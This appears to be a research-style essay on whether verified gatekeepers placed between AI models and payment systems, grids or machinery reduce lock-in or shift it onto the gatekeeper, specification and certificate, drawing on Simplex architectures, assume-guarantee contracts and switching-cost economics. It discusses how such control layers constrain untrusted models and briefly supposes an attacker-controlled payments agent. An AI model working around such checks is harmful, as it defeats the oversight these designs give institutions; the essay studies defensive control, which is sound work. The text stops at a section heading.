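# Whether verified gatekeepers reduce AI lock-in or move it

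## What a verified gatekeeper is and how lock-in is measured

A verified gatekeeper is a fixed program that sits between an AI model and whatever the model acts on, such as machinery, a payment system or a database. It checks every action the model proposes against a specification, a written statement of what the system must or must not do, and lets through only the actions that meet it. "Verified" means that engineers have proved mathematically, under stated assumptions, that the program enforces the specification. They don't have to prove anything about the model itself. Engineers also call such programs "wrappers" or "shields", and call the model behind one the "wrapped model".

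An institution that builds its work around an AI model may later find the model hard to replace. Supporters of gatekeepers argue that a gatekeeper removes much of this difficulty because the safety argument rests on the gatekeeper, so the institution can change the model behind it. Critics reply that the institution then depends on the gatekeeper, its specification and the certificate an outside authority has issued for it. Judging between these views requires a description of the system's parts and a way to measure dependence.

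### The path of one action

Electricity grids make a convenient example. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, lists grid balancing among the possible early uses of what it calls a "gatekeeper". (Dalrymple's gatekeeper is a larger assembly that itself contains AI systems. The disagreement over lock-in concerns the narrower thing, a fixed checking program.)

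Suppose a grid operator uses a model to balance supply and demand, and the model proposes to raise one power station's output by 40 megawatts over the next five minutes. The proposal passes through the interface, a fixed form with fields for the station, the amount and the time window. The interface blocks any proposal that does not fit this form.

The gatekeeper reads the proposal together with current measurements from the grid. It calculates how the change would affect the flow on each line and compares the result with the specification, which might require that no line carry more than its rated load. If every line stays within its rating, the gatekeeper passes the instruction to the actuator, the equipment that changes the station's output. If one line would reach 103% of its rating, the gatekeeper blocks the instruction, and the model may propose something else. If no proposal passes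 in time, the fallback takes over. This separately assured routine is usually much simpler than the model, and might hold the stations to their last safe schedule and call on reserves. Control engineers call this combination of untrusted controller, check and trusted fallback the Simplex architecture.

The gatekeeper never looks inside the model. It tests instructions only for safety, so it will approve a wasteful instruction that doesn't overload any line.

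### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, gives the general theory behind such designs. It describes a family of systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee, either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the grid example, the equations for line flows are the world model, the load limits are the specification, and the gatekeeper acts as the verifier during operation.

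In the paper's formal version, a policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what follows. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls in a permissible set.

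Since π appears in that expression, a new model would seem to require a new verification. A gatekeeper can avoid this, because π can stand for the joint behaviour of the model, gatekeeper and fallback. If the gatekeeper blocks every unsafe action whatever the model proposes, and the fallback is also safe, one proof covers any model that fits the interface. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for both proof before deployment and checking during operation, and their framework does not require the AI system to be produced in any particular way.

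The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of k steps, a policy proved safe relative to it will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, this lower bound is about 90% over a hundred steps. They therefore suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the world model has failed, with a trustworthy backup ready to bring the system to a safe state. In their example of a self-driving car, the backup has a smaller specification than the main system and relies on weaker assumptions about the road.

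Many products that filter the output of AI models may be useful, but they fall well short of being verified gatekeepers. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, no guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to check, and they put the threshold for strong guarantees at level 8. Ad hoc testing reaches level 1. They rate specifications on a separate scale from 0 to 7, where a rule in ordinary language that a second AI model interprets is at level 2.

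### Switching cost and lock-in

The terms "switching cost" and "lock-in" come from economics. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) say that a buyer faces a switching cost when he must repeat an investment for a new seller that he already made for the old one. The investment may be in equipment, in setting up a relationship or in learning to use a product, and part of the cost may be psychological. For an institution, the switching cost is the money, time and risk involved in replacing one supplier or component with another. An institution is locked in when that cost makes it keep a component it would otherwise replace. Farrell and Klemperer add that lock-in is seldom absolute, so it is better to ask how much of it there is than whether it exists.

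Switching costs include learning costs and transactional costs. A buyer who has learned two products can go back to the first without learning it again, but someone who returns rented equipment and rents elsewhere pays again on every move. An institution that changes AI models can face both kinds of cost. Staff who know two models can move between them easily, but the institution may have to renew an approval that has lapsed.

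Their small model shows why the size of the switching cost matters. Two identical suppliers each have cost c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second. The buyer needs one unit in each period and pays s to switch, and neither supplier can commit to its later price. In the second period the incumbent can charge just under c₂ + s, because the rival cannot charge less than c₂ and the buyer would also have to pay s. Both suppliers foresee this profit and compete for it, which drives the first-period price down to c₁ − s. The buyer pays a total of c₁ + c₂, the same as if switching were free.

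That favorable result depends on the model's simplicity. Farrell and Klemperer judge that switching costs more often raise prices and that they make large-scale entry by new suppliers harder. Sellers in other markets are known to charge little at first and more later. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) mentions printers sold below cost with expensive ink. A gatekeeper supplier could likewise sell the first version cheaply and charge more for updates. In AI too, s sets how far an incumbent can raise its price before the buyer leaves.

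Economists rarely observe the switching cost, s, directly. Some studies infer it from purchase histories. Farrell and Klemperer cite one on US federal agencies that bought mainframe computers in the 1970s, which found that agencies tended to stay with their existing vendor even after controlling for other reasons the two might suit each other. Other studies infer the cost from prices and market shares, and one of these estimated it at about 4% of the loan for Norwegian bank customers. These estimates assume that buyers ignore the future, which Farrell and Klemperer consider a defect.

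### What ties an institution to a model

Switching is easier to observe with AI models because suppliers force it. When a company retires a model it offers over the internet, every application that calls that model must change. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) collected thousands of these changes from open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Notice periods ranged from two weeks to a year.

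Integration, the code that connects an application to a model, created little lock-in in most cases. Developers had written the model's name directly into the source code in 94% of the applications, yet the median change for an application that only sent prompts was 6 added lines. For applications built on a fine-tuned model, one that the developer had trained further on its own data, the median was nearly 700. Only 3% of the changes were in code that already had an abstraction layer, a common interface for calling several models. Kim concludes that such a layer makes the repair smaller, but the raw medians show the opposite (20 added lines with a layer, 8 without), perhaps because larger applications tend to have layers.

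Only 8% of the changes went to a different provider. The economics literature mostly studies switching between firms, but Farrell and Klemperer note that IBM's customers once faced switching costs when moving between IBM's own computers. Users of AI models are in a similar position, since they still have to integrate and test a successor from the same company.

Counting lines of code also misses most of the work a careful institution does. Fewer than one in twenty of Kim's commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, a set of tests to check whether the new model does the job as well as the old one. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes this work at Verint, whose question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint has had to replace models roughly every twelve months. Eleven candidates passed internal vetting for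 bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability, but two of them were then dropped because they could not reliably produce the structured output the product required. The team then graded 146 answers by hand to find out how far it could trust its automatic scoring.

Prompts, the written instructions that a developer tunes to one model, locked Verint in less than one might expect, because neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved on the prompt written for the old model. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first such change at the software firm Tursio took a couple of months, and that a structured routine of tests and prompt repairs cut this to a couple of weeks. Part of the switching cost evidently comes from doing it for the first time.

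Staff habits and outside approvals matter more in a large public institution. In March 2026 the US Defense Secretary ordered the Pentagon to stop using the models of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, within six months. According to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), users resisted because they thought the alternatives were worse, and some went back to querying large datasets by hand in Excel. Maven, a military intelligence and targeting platform, contained many prompts and workflows that its supplier had built with Anthropic's tools. One contractor expected recertification to take months, and the head of another estimated that certifying a replacement system would take 12 to 18 months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the department expected to finish moving its classified work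 about seven months after the order. That is faster than the 12-to-18-month estimate, but the migration was fast-tracked under a direct order, so it is a poor guide to what a hospital or a bank would face.

IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports an IBM survey of 1,000 executives, 71% of whom said that switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult. IBM sells in this market, and the survey measured opinions about switching, which may not match its actual cost.

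### Telling a reduction from a relocation

A gatekeeper could lower the cost of changing the model but still leave the institution tied to something else. The formula and numbers below help distinguish reducing lock-in from moving it. They are illustrative and do not come from a published source.

Suppose an institution changes its model n times over some period. Without a gatekeeper each change costs V, and the total is nV. With a gatekeeper each change costs a smaller amount v. This still covers integration, prompts and tests of performance, but it no longer covers a full safety approval. Certifying one version of the gatekeeper costs G, and over the same period the institution needs m versions, the first included. The total is then nv + mG, which is less than nV when

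m/n < (V − v)/G.

The left side is the number of gatekeeper versions per model change. The right side is the saving per model change divided by the cost of one gatekeeper version. With V = 100, v = 20, G = 400 and n = 10, the right side is 0.2, so the gatekeeper lowers total cost if the institution needs fewer than two versions over ten model changes.

| Case | Total over ten model changes | Cost of one more model change | Cost of replacing the gatekeeper |
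|---|---|---|---|
| No gatekeeper | 1,000 | 100 | none |
| One version | 600 | 20 | 400 |
| Two versions | 1,000 | 20 | 400 |
| Three versions | 1,400 | 20 | 400 |

The result is sensitive to v. Dalrymple and colleagues give a reason to think v is small: a developer must repeat thorough tests for each new AI system, whereas specifications and verification methods, once they exist, could serve many systems at a much lower marginal cost. They expect this but give no figures. If v were 60 instead of 20, even a single gatekeeper version would only break even. With the original numbers and one version, the institution needs five model changes to recover the 400 units, which would take about five years at Verint's pace.

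In the one-version case, the institution has saved 400 units. Its model supplier could previously charge up to about 100 more than a rival before the institution had reason to leave, and that margin has shrunk to 20. But if an outside firm supplies the gatekeeper, and replacing it means paying for a full certification, that firm has a margin of about 400. Total cost has fallen, while the largest margin available to any one supplier has quadrupled. This is relocation of lock-in, in which the cost of replacing the model falls but the institution takes on a new, high cost of replacing the gatekeeper, the specification or the certificate.

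Even those margins assume that a rival exists. In Farrell and Klemperer's model, the incumbent charges no more than c₂ + s only because another supplier would sell at c₂. If no other supplier can do the work, the only limit is what the institution would pay rather than go without. Measuring lock-in therefore also requires counting the independent suppliers that could provide each part. Two firms that resell the same underlying model count as one, and if a model developer also sells the gatekeeper, the institution depends on it for both. An institution that writes its own gatekeeper avoids the supplier's margin, but it still pays 400 for each new version, which may be enough to deter it from updating an outdated specification.

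## The case that a fixed gatekeeper makes models interchangeable

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture so that they could replace software in machinery that has to keep running. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents it as a way to upgrade a control system safely while it is operating, and applies it to a process used in semiconductor manufacturing. Supporters of gatekeepers want to be able to replace AI models in the same way.

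### Simplex and the risk of upgrades

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes lock-in without using the word. In one factory, the research department had improved yield and quality in a pilot plant, but the main plant never adopted the change because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production. In another factory, integrating a new machine cost several times as much as the machine itself. From these anecdotes, Sha and colleagues conclude that operators keep outdated equipment because their systems can't tolerate a mistake in a new component. Sha (1998), in *Dependable system upgrade*, adds that for at least twenty years technology had advanced far faster than users adopted it.

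Vendors also force changes on their customers. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi observe in *Evolving dependable real-time systems* that commercial components keep a system affordable but expose its owner to vendor-driven upgrades. Users of AI models face the same problem whenever a supplier retires a model.

The standard protection against faults was to run the same program on several computers and follow the majority. Sha and colleagues noticed that this gets in the way of upgrades, which they called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new program has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues therefore allowed two controllers to produce different outputs as long as both satisfy the same requirements on their inputs, outputs and the state of the plant (the machinery under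 control). The requirements don't cover the controllers' internal states, so programs that work in entirely different ways can satisfy them. That makes the idea suitable for AI models, whose internal workings are hard to specify.

Simplex runs two controllers. The advanced controller, which nobody has verified, normally operates the plant because it performs better. A verified baseline controller stands by as the fallback. A verified decision module monitors the plant and switches to the baseline controller if the plant might otherwise leave its safe region before the next check. (The advanced controller corresponds to the wrapped model and the decision module to the gatekeeper, although this decision module judges the state of the plant instead of each proposed command.)

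The decision module has to check more than whether the next state is safe, because machinery has inertia. A car one metre from a wall hasn't hit it yet, but at 50 km/h no controller can stop it in time. Engineers therefore work out in advance the states from which the baseline controller can still keep the plant safe, and the module has to switch to that controller before the plant leaves them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of this calculation that treats the advanced controller as "maximally nondeterministic", meaning that it might issue any command at any time. This version therefore already allows for anything a replacement controller could do.

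Sha and colleagues also describe how to replace a controller. The new controller starts up and receives live data, and the system monitors its commands without using them. Once the new controller's output has settled, the system turns off the old one and lets the new one take over. They demonstrated the architecture with a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, and invited the audience to rewrite the control program while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that control could improve but couldn't get worse. A pendulum is a small system with well-known equations, so the demonstration is better evidence for the principle than for its use on a power grid.

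Sha (2001) later gave the design a more general rationale, proposing "using simplicity to control complexity". The proposal questioned many engineers' belief that building a program in several different ways makes a system robust. Crenshaw (2008) describes Sha's approach as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Suppose, for example, that engineers can verify bubble sort, a simple but slow way to sort a list, but not quicksort, which is usually fast. They run quicksort first and pass its output to bubble sort, which makes one quick pass if the list is already in order and takes more time if it has to correct mistakes. The engineers must ensure that quicksort can only reorder the items, since bubble sort can't restore a missing one. With that restriction in place, they can replace quicksort with any other sorting program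 without proving anything new. Supporters expect to be able to replace AI models behind a verified gatekeeper in the same way.

### Black-Box Simplex

The baseline controller takes the most work in the original design, because engineers have to prove it safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that there is a direct way to construct one for a plant with linear equations and linear limits, but none for nonlinear plants. An institution could therefore be able to replace its AI model but not its baseline controller. Mehmood and colleagues' version removes the need to verify either controller.

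The advanced controller proposes a command. A second controller, also unverified, extends it into a sequence that starts with this command and ends somewhere safe. For a car, the rest of the sequence might steer it to the side of the road and stop it. The decision module then calculates where the whole sequence would take the plant, allowing for disturbances. It accepts the sequence only if the plant stays safe throughout and would remain safe if the last command were repeated forever. It then stores the sequence and carries out the proposed command. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the decision module carries out the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

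Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that the plant stays safe "regardless of the outputs" of both controllers, provided that the system starts with a safe stored sequence of commands and the decision module accepts only safe sequences. At each step, the decision module either keeps the rest of the stored sequence, which is still safe, or replaces it with another that has passed the check. Every command the plant receives therefore comes from a safe sequence, whatever the quality of the controllers.

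Their simulations include controllers that do fail. In one, three F-16s fly towards the same point, controlled by neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. With the networks alone, two aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module in place and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach is 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with fifteen. In another simulation, twelve robots cross a circle, and the decision module rejects the proposed commands ten times. All twelve reach their targets without a collision.

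The aircraft simulations can't show what would happen if the model of the plant were wrong, because the decision module predicts the flights with the same equations that generate them. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a plant behaves, so a Simplex design made for the intact plant may no longer work. Supporters of a fixed gatekeeper can accept this limit because the guarantee depends on the aircraft's dynamics, which don't change when a software company releases a new AI model.

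Mehmood and colleagues have a separate theorem about usefulness, which does depend on the controllers. The advanced controller keeps full control only if each of its commands leaves a safe way to continue, the second controller always finds that way, and the decision module accepts every safe sequence. A decision module that rejected everything would still satisfy the safety theorem. The case for interchangeability therefore covers only safety, and a replacement model may still perform poorly.

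### Assume-guarantee reasoning

The original Simplex has one plant and one pair of controllers, but an institution's system has many parts. Supporters need a reason why replacing one part leaves the argument about the others intact, and assume-guarantee reasoning provides it. Each part has a contract (A, G), where A is an assumption about the part's surroundings and G is what the part guarantees when A holds. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, liken a contract to the information in a component's datasheet. A part meets its contract if A ⇒ G ("A implies G") is true of its behaviour, so the contract doesn't guarantee G when A is false.

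Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, give the simplest rule for combining parts:

1. Part M₁ satisfies property P whenever assumption A holds.
2. Part M₂ makes A hold.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

Engineers can prove the first two lines separately, with different tools, and never have to analyse the combined system. More elaborate rules cover parts that depend on each other in a circle. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider finding suitable assumptions the main challenge, and say it is usually difficult manual work.

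Replacement depends on a relation between contracts called refinement. Suppose the old part has contract (A, G) and the new one has contract (A\*, G\*). The new contract refines the old one if

A ⇒ A\* and (A\* ⇒ G\*) ⇒ (A ⇒ G).

The new part may assume less and guarantee more than the old one. Suppose an old braking unit needs distance readings accurate to one metre and stops the car within three seconds. A new unit that tolerates errors of two metres and stops the car within two seconds can replace it. A unit that stops the car in one second but needs readings accurate to half a metre can't, because the rest of the system guarantees readings accurate only to one metre.

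A valid replacement leaves the proof for the whole system intact. The other parts already make A true, and A implies A\*, so the new part's assumptions hold. The new part therefore behaves as its contract specifies, and by the second condition it also delivers G. The rest of the proof used only G, so it doesn't have to change. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) conclude in *ScenicProver* that engineers who work with contracts need to test or verify only the parts that have changed, whereas any modification invalidates earlier tests if the system was tested only as a whole.

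An institution can also calculate what it should require of a part it hasn't bought yet. Narter and colleagues call this operation the quotient. If the whole system must meet (A, G) and an existing part has contract (A′, G′), the missing part gets

- the assumption A ∧ (¬A′ ∨ G′), and
- the guarantee (A′ ∧ G) ∨ ¬A ∨ (A′ ∧ ¬G′),

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". This is the least demanding contract that will do the job. In their emergency-braking example, the car's speed in metres per second must not exceed the distance to the obstacle in metres, less one. The car follows speed commands to within half a metre per second. A supervisor that commands at most the distance less 1.5 therefore meets the safety requirement, so with an obstacle 5 metres away it may command up to 3.5 metres per second. (The system must also make progress when the road is clear.) Any supervisor that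 meets the calculated contract will do, whoever makes it.

Writing a contract for an unverified AI model doesn't guarantee that the model will satisfy it. Phan and colleagues therefore build Simplex into the parts of a system, using a decision module and a baseline controller to enforce each part's contract. Engineers can then change the advanced controller in any of those parts. However, Phan and colleagues warn that wrapping every part independently isn't enough. In their ground rover, the planning component sends the rover back to the last power station when the battery runs low. The design assumes that the rover will use no more energy on the way back than it used on the way out. The navigation component's baseline controller guarantees this but its advanced controller doesn't, so when planning switches to its fallback, navigation has to switch too. An institution with several models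 would need to design their gatekeepers together, but it could still replace the models one at a time.

### A payments agent with a daily cap

An invented example shows how much the argument can achieve. A company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers up to £50,000 a day in total. The agent fills in a form with the payee, the invoice number and the amount. The gatekeeper adds the amount to the day's total in the ledger and releases the payment only if the new total is no more than £50,000. Suppose the company has already paid out £42,000 that day. If the agent proposes a payment of £9,000, the gatekeeper refuses it because the total would reach £51,000. A payment of £8,000 would pass. If the agent has nothing else to propose, the fallback holds the invoice until the next day.

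Let S be the total paid so far that day, starting at zero. A payment of p goes out only if S + p ≤ 50,000, and the total then becomes S + p. A refusal leaves S unchanged. S therefore never exceeds 50,000, wherever the proposals come from.

The proof relies on an accurate ledger. If a manager has paid £3,000 by telephone without recording it, the true total could reach £53,000. The ledger also has to count payments that the gatekeeper has approved but the bank hasn't yet sent. Otherwise two proposals of £5,000, each checked against a total of £42,000, would both pass and bring the total to £52,000. The interface must reject negative amounts, which would lower the recorded total and allow more spending. The gatekeeper must also be the agent's only route to the bank. Sha and colleagues set a similar condition for their safety unit, which handles all communication between the software it protects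 and the rest of the system.

All of these conditions concern the ledger, the interface and the bank connection. Narter and colleagues' formula confirms that the model has no obligations. Let L stand for "the ledger is accurate" and K for "the day's payments total at most £50,000". The system must meet (L, K), and the gatekeeper's contract is also (L, K). The guarantee left for the model is then

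(L ∧ K) ∨ ¬L ∨ (L ∧ ¬K),

which is true in every possible case. Every model meets this contract, so the company can switch to a cheaper model or another supplier's without touching the proof. The cap would hold even if an attacker had taken control of the model.

A model under an attacker's control could still pay a fraudster £50,000 every day. Suppose the company therefore adds a rule H to the specification, which says that every payment is for a genuine invoice. The gatekeeper can check that an invoice number has the right format and that nobody has paid it before. It can't check that the invoice is genuine, because the form can't establish whether the supplier delivered anything. The system must now guarantee K ∧ H, while the gatekeeper still guarantees only K. According to the formula, the model may assume L and K and must guarantee H.

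The company's evidence for H might be a test in which its current model detected nearly all of a set of forged invoices. This would support an estimate of how often that model fails, which is weaker than a proof and doesn't apply to other models. If the company changes models, the proof of the cap still holds, but the company has no evidence for H until it tests the new one.

Supporters can reply that the company could give the gatekeeper more to check by requiring every invoice to match a purchase order and a signed delivery note. The specification would then refer to matching records instead of genuineness, the model would again have no obligations, and the proof would assume that the purchasing records are accurate. This works where an institution can express what it wants in terms of records it trusts. It doesn't help if a forger can also plant a false delivery note, and some tasks have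 no such records. For example, a hospital that uses a model to decide which referral letters are urgent needs the model's judgment itself.

### Learned components that carry obligations

Engineers can still write a contract for a model that has to guarantee something, but they need evidence that this particular model meets it. Păsăreanu and colleagues try to prove this. They group nearby training examples that have the same correct label, and each group defines a region with a centre and a radius. A solver then checks whether the neural network gives the correct label to every possible input in the region, including inputs that weren't in the training data.

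They applied the method to neural networks for ACAS Xu, which take measurements such as the distance and angle of another aircraft and recommend a turn or report that there is no conflict. The solver proved 177 regions safe. In 125 of them the network never gives a wrong answer, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular wrong answer. One resulting contract guarantees that the network reports no conflict for any input within 0.28 of a certain point, on a normalised scale.

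Păsăreanu and colleagues also sketch how such contracts could support a proof about a whole car, which must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle guarantees that the car stops in time if the network reports a red light. The network's contract guarantees that it recognises red lights, but only for images inside the regions the solver has proved. The researchers therefore call the evidence "conditional" and propose guards that take fail-safe action when an image falls outside those regions. Engineers can also test a component instead of proving its contract, but Păsăreanu and colleagues note that this gives only empirical guarantees.

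The contracts describe inputs and correct answers, so a company could keep their wording when it retrains or replaces the network. The solver would have to check every region again, and some might fail. Mehmood and colleagues also used networks derived from ACAS Xu but proved nothing about them, because their decision module checks every manoeuvre before the aircraft flies it. Replacing those networks would not change the safety proof.

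Most learned components are harder to verify formally. *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) divides a rover's navigation into obstacle detection, route planning and route choice. It formally verifies the contracts for planning and choice but leaves detection to testing, because detection may contain a learned component. The planner's contract assumes that detection has reported obstacles correctly, so the conclusion about the whole rover depends on detection, the least certain part.

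Vin and colleagues' tool, ScenicProver, keeps track of such mixtures. For each contract, it computes a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds, and a confidence in that bound. The evidence can be a proof in Lean (a programming language for computer-checked proofs), a set of simulations, or an assumption the user states openly. When ScenicProver combines two parts with bounds p₁ and p₂, it computes a combined bound of p₁ + p₂ − 1 and multiplies the confidences. Two parts with bounds of 99% therefore give a combined bound of 98%.

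Their main example is an emergency braking system that measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera. A machine learning system interprets the camera's images, and nobody guarantees its accuracy. The braking system uses the median of the three readings. The table shows the evidence for each part and, in the last column, what would happen to that evidence if the manufacturer installed a new camera model. The last column is an inference from the structure of the example.

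| Evidence | What it covers | After a change of camera model |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | The median calculation, and a safety filter that brakes fully when the measured distance is too short | Still valid |
| Assumption | The radar and laser within their rated conditions, the speedometer, and the effect of full braking | Still valid |
| Simulation | The distance estimate outside the rated conditions | Repeat |

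After eight hours of simulation, Vin and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 94.59% on the probability that the car keeps its distance, with 99.8% confidence. Without the manufacturers' guarantees for the radar and laser, the same amount of simulation gave 91.55%. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall, the corresponding bounds were 99.81% and 99.61%. These figures hold only for the simulated systems and depend on the assumptions. In the braking example, Vin and colleagues simply assumed that full braking has a 99% probability of slowing the car as expected, which by itself lowers the final bound by one percentage point. A bound of 94.59% is also much weaker than the payments proof, which rules out exceeding the cap as long as its assumptions hold.

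When the radar and laser are both accurate to within a given error, the median of the three readings is too, whatever the camera reports. Both are that accurate in 35% of the simulated cases, and the manufacturer could install any camera model without retesting those cases. In the other 65%, the estimate may depend on the camera, so the manufacturer would have to rerun the simulations for a new model.

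## The case that lock-in moves to the gatekeeper

The payments company can replace its agent without changing the proof because everything around the agent stays the same, including the form, the ledger and the spending cap. The safety argument depends on these parts staying fixed, and critics of gatekeepers argue that an institution that builds enough on them may find them harder to replace than any model.

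No published work appears to make the whole argument about verified gatekeepers. Mouzouni (2026), in *Context Kubernetes*, comes closest. He predicts that the orchestration layer, the software that controls what AI agents across an organisation may see and do, will become more valuable than the agents and outlast every model. He also finds that governance (permissions, approvals and audit records) is the part of today's agent platforms most tied to one vendor. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, for example, can't govern an agent built with LangGraph, an open-source framework. Mouzouni rates lock-in as low for LangGraph and similar frameworks, but says open-source frameworks provide no governance. Buyers who want governance therefore have to either accept some lock-in or build the governance themselves.

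His historical evidence is weaker. He says VMware was worth more than any single hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), but VMware itself sold a hypervisor. His other example is Kubernetes, which manages software containers across many computers. It has lasted, but it is open source, so no owner can charge users for staying.

The rest of the argument has to be pieced together from the economics of modularity and software engineering. It has four mechanisms, each of which could operate without the others.

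### Frozen design rules

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark's book *Design Rules* explains how designers can change one part of a product without disturbing the rest. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, an example taken from the book, distinguishes hidden modules, where decisions don't affect other modules, from visible modules, which contain design rules that the designers of hidden modules must follow for the parts to work together. The book's best-known case is IBM's System/360 family of computers. According to Vermeir's review (2025), IBM's engineers divided the design into modules connected by interfaces, which left each module's designers largely free to choose how it worked inside.

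A wrapped AI model is a hidden module, and the gatekeeper's interface and specification are design rules. Each additional part built to those rules adds to the work of changing them. Suppose the payments company decides that every proposed payment must include a delivery-note number. Changing the gatekeeper takes 10 days' work, and adapting each agent that uses its form takes 2. The total is 12 days' work with one agent and 70 with 30 agents. Replacing the model behind any one agent takes the same amount of work in both cases.

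Some designs encourage this growth. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) proposes a system in which a model upgrade requires no code changes, while one shared gateway holds every connection to the company's databases, documents and accounts. Once someone adds a connection, every team can use it. The pattern of dependence is the same as with a verified gatekeeper, although the gateway isn't one because the model itself judges which of its actions are risky. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) acknowledges that putting all agents behind one layer creates a related problem, because every agent stops when the layer fails.

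Frozen rules also limit what a new model can contribute. In a 2004 talk transcribed in Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014), Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen explained that interface standards leave engineers so little freedom that they have to settle for less than the best achievable performance. The grid operator's form, for example, covers only one power station at a time. A later model might save fuel by planning all the stations together, but it couldn't submit such a plan until somebody changed the form, the gatekeeper and the proof.

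Supporters can reply that many changes needn't disturb existing agents. If the payments company starts paying in euros, it can add a currency field and treat a blank as pounds, so the old agents would still work. This doesn't help with the delivery-note rule, because a gatekeeper that accepted forms without the number wouldn't be enforcing the rule. An institution can often extend an interface with little work, but it may have to adapt every agent when it tightens the specification.

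AI may also reduce the cost of adapting them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI can move customers between systems cheaply because the work has clear criteria for success. On this view, durable lock-in comes only from information that a customer can't export and from other parties who refuse to move. An AI system might rewrite the company's thirty agents in an afternoon, but it couldn't make the company's bank accept a new form.

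Institutions could test this mechanism. If it holds, a gatekeeper's interface should change less often, and each change should cost more, as more agents depend on it. It would be evidence against the mechanism if institutions with dozens of agents changed their interfaces as often and as cheaply as institutions with one.

### Behaviour that nobody promised

An institution can also come to depend on things the specification doesn't mention. Software engineers call this Hyrum's law. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of research on software updates, describes the law as saying that users will eventually depend on any behaviour they can observe, including bugs. Six of the studies it covers report changes that broke other people's programs when the maintainers hadn't expected them to. In some cases, the maintainers had changed a function to make its behaviour more reasonable.

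*Who Broke Me?* (2026) describes a small example, a chat program for organising coffee-shop polls that used a function from lodash, a JavaScript library, to pick three venues at random. In a later version of lodash, the function ignored the number three and returned a single venue. JavaScript doesn't check how many values a program passes to a function, so the call still ran. The chat program then stored an empty list of venues and failed six tests, and the error messages didn't mention lodash.

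A verified gatekeeper can cause the same trouble without violating its specification. Suppose the payments form can't read an amount that contains a comma, and the agent writes a comma in every amount of £1,000 or more. The interface blocks these payments, so a clerk makes them by hand after looking at the invoice. The company gets used to this and drops its other checks on large invoices. A new version of the interface then reads commas correctly. The proof of the £50,000 cap is still valid, but large payments now go out without anyone looking at them. Replacing the agent with a model that doesn't write commas would have the same effect.

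The institution may not know that it depends on such accidents. On the podcast The Innovation Show, Baldwin argues that companies need to map their workflows before they can use AI agents effectively, and most have never done so. The interview also covers Clark's example of the Chevrolet Vega, a small car that vibrated apart on the test track because its makers' unwritten knowledge came from building big cars. If a company fine-tunes a model on a record of accepted and refused proposals, the model may learn unwritten rules too, including to avoid the kinds of proposals that were refused only by accident.

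The best reply to this argument is that a gatekeeper can be small. Engineers can read a program that enforces a payments cap, but they can't usefully read a large AI model. They can also strengthen the specification so that the gatekeeper must accept every proposal that meets the rules, as well as refuse any that doesn't. An accidental refusal such as the comma problem would then count as a fault, and verification could find it before anyone relied on the gatekeeper.

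This is harder when the check is complicated. Mehmood and colleagues' decision module rejects a sequence of commands if checking it takes too long, so a faster computer could change which proposals pass without anyone editing the program. A specification that covered every such detail would be almost as long as the program, and the institution would have even less freedom to change it.

Before an update, institutions can test how much they depend on the gatekeeper's unwritten behaviour. They can run a year's recorded proposals through the old and new versions, list every decision that differs, and ask who relied on the old one. If updates repeatedly produced only the intended differences and nothing else failed, Hyrum's law would matter little for gatekeepers. That is plausible for a gatekeeper with a few users in one company, but less so for a commercial product with thousands.

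### A certificate for one version

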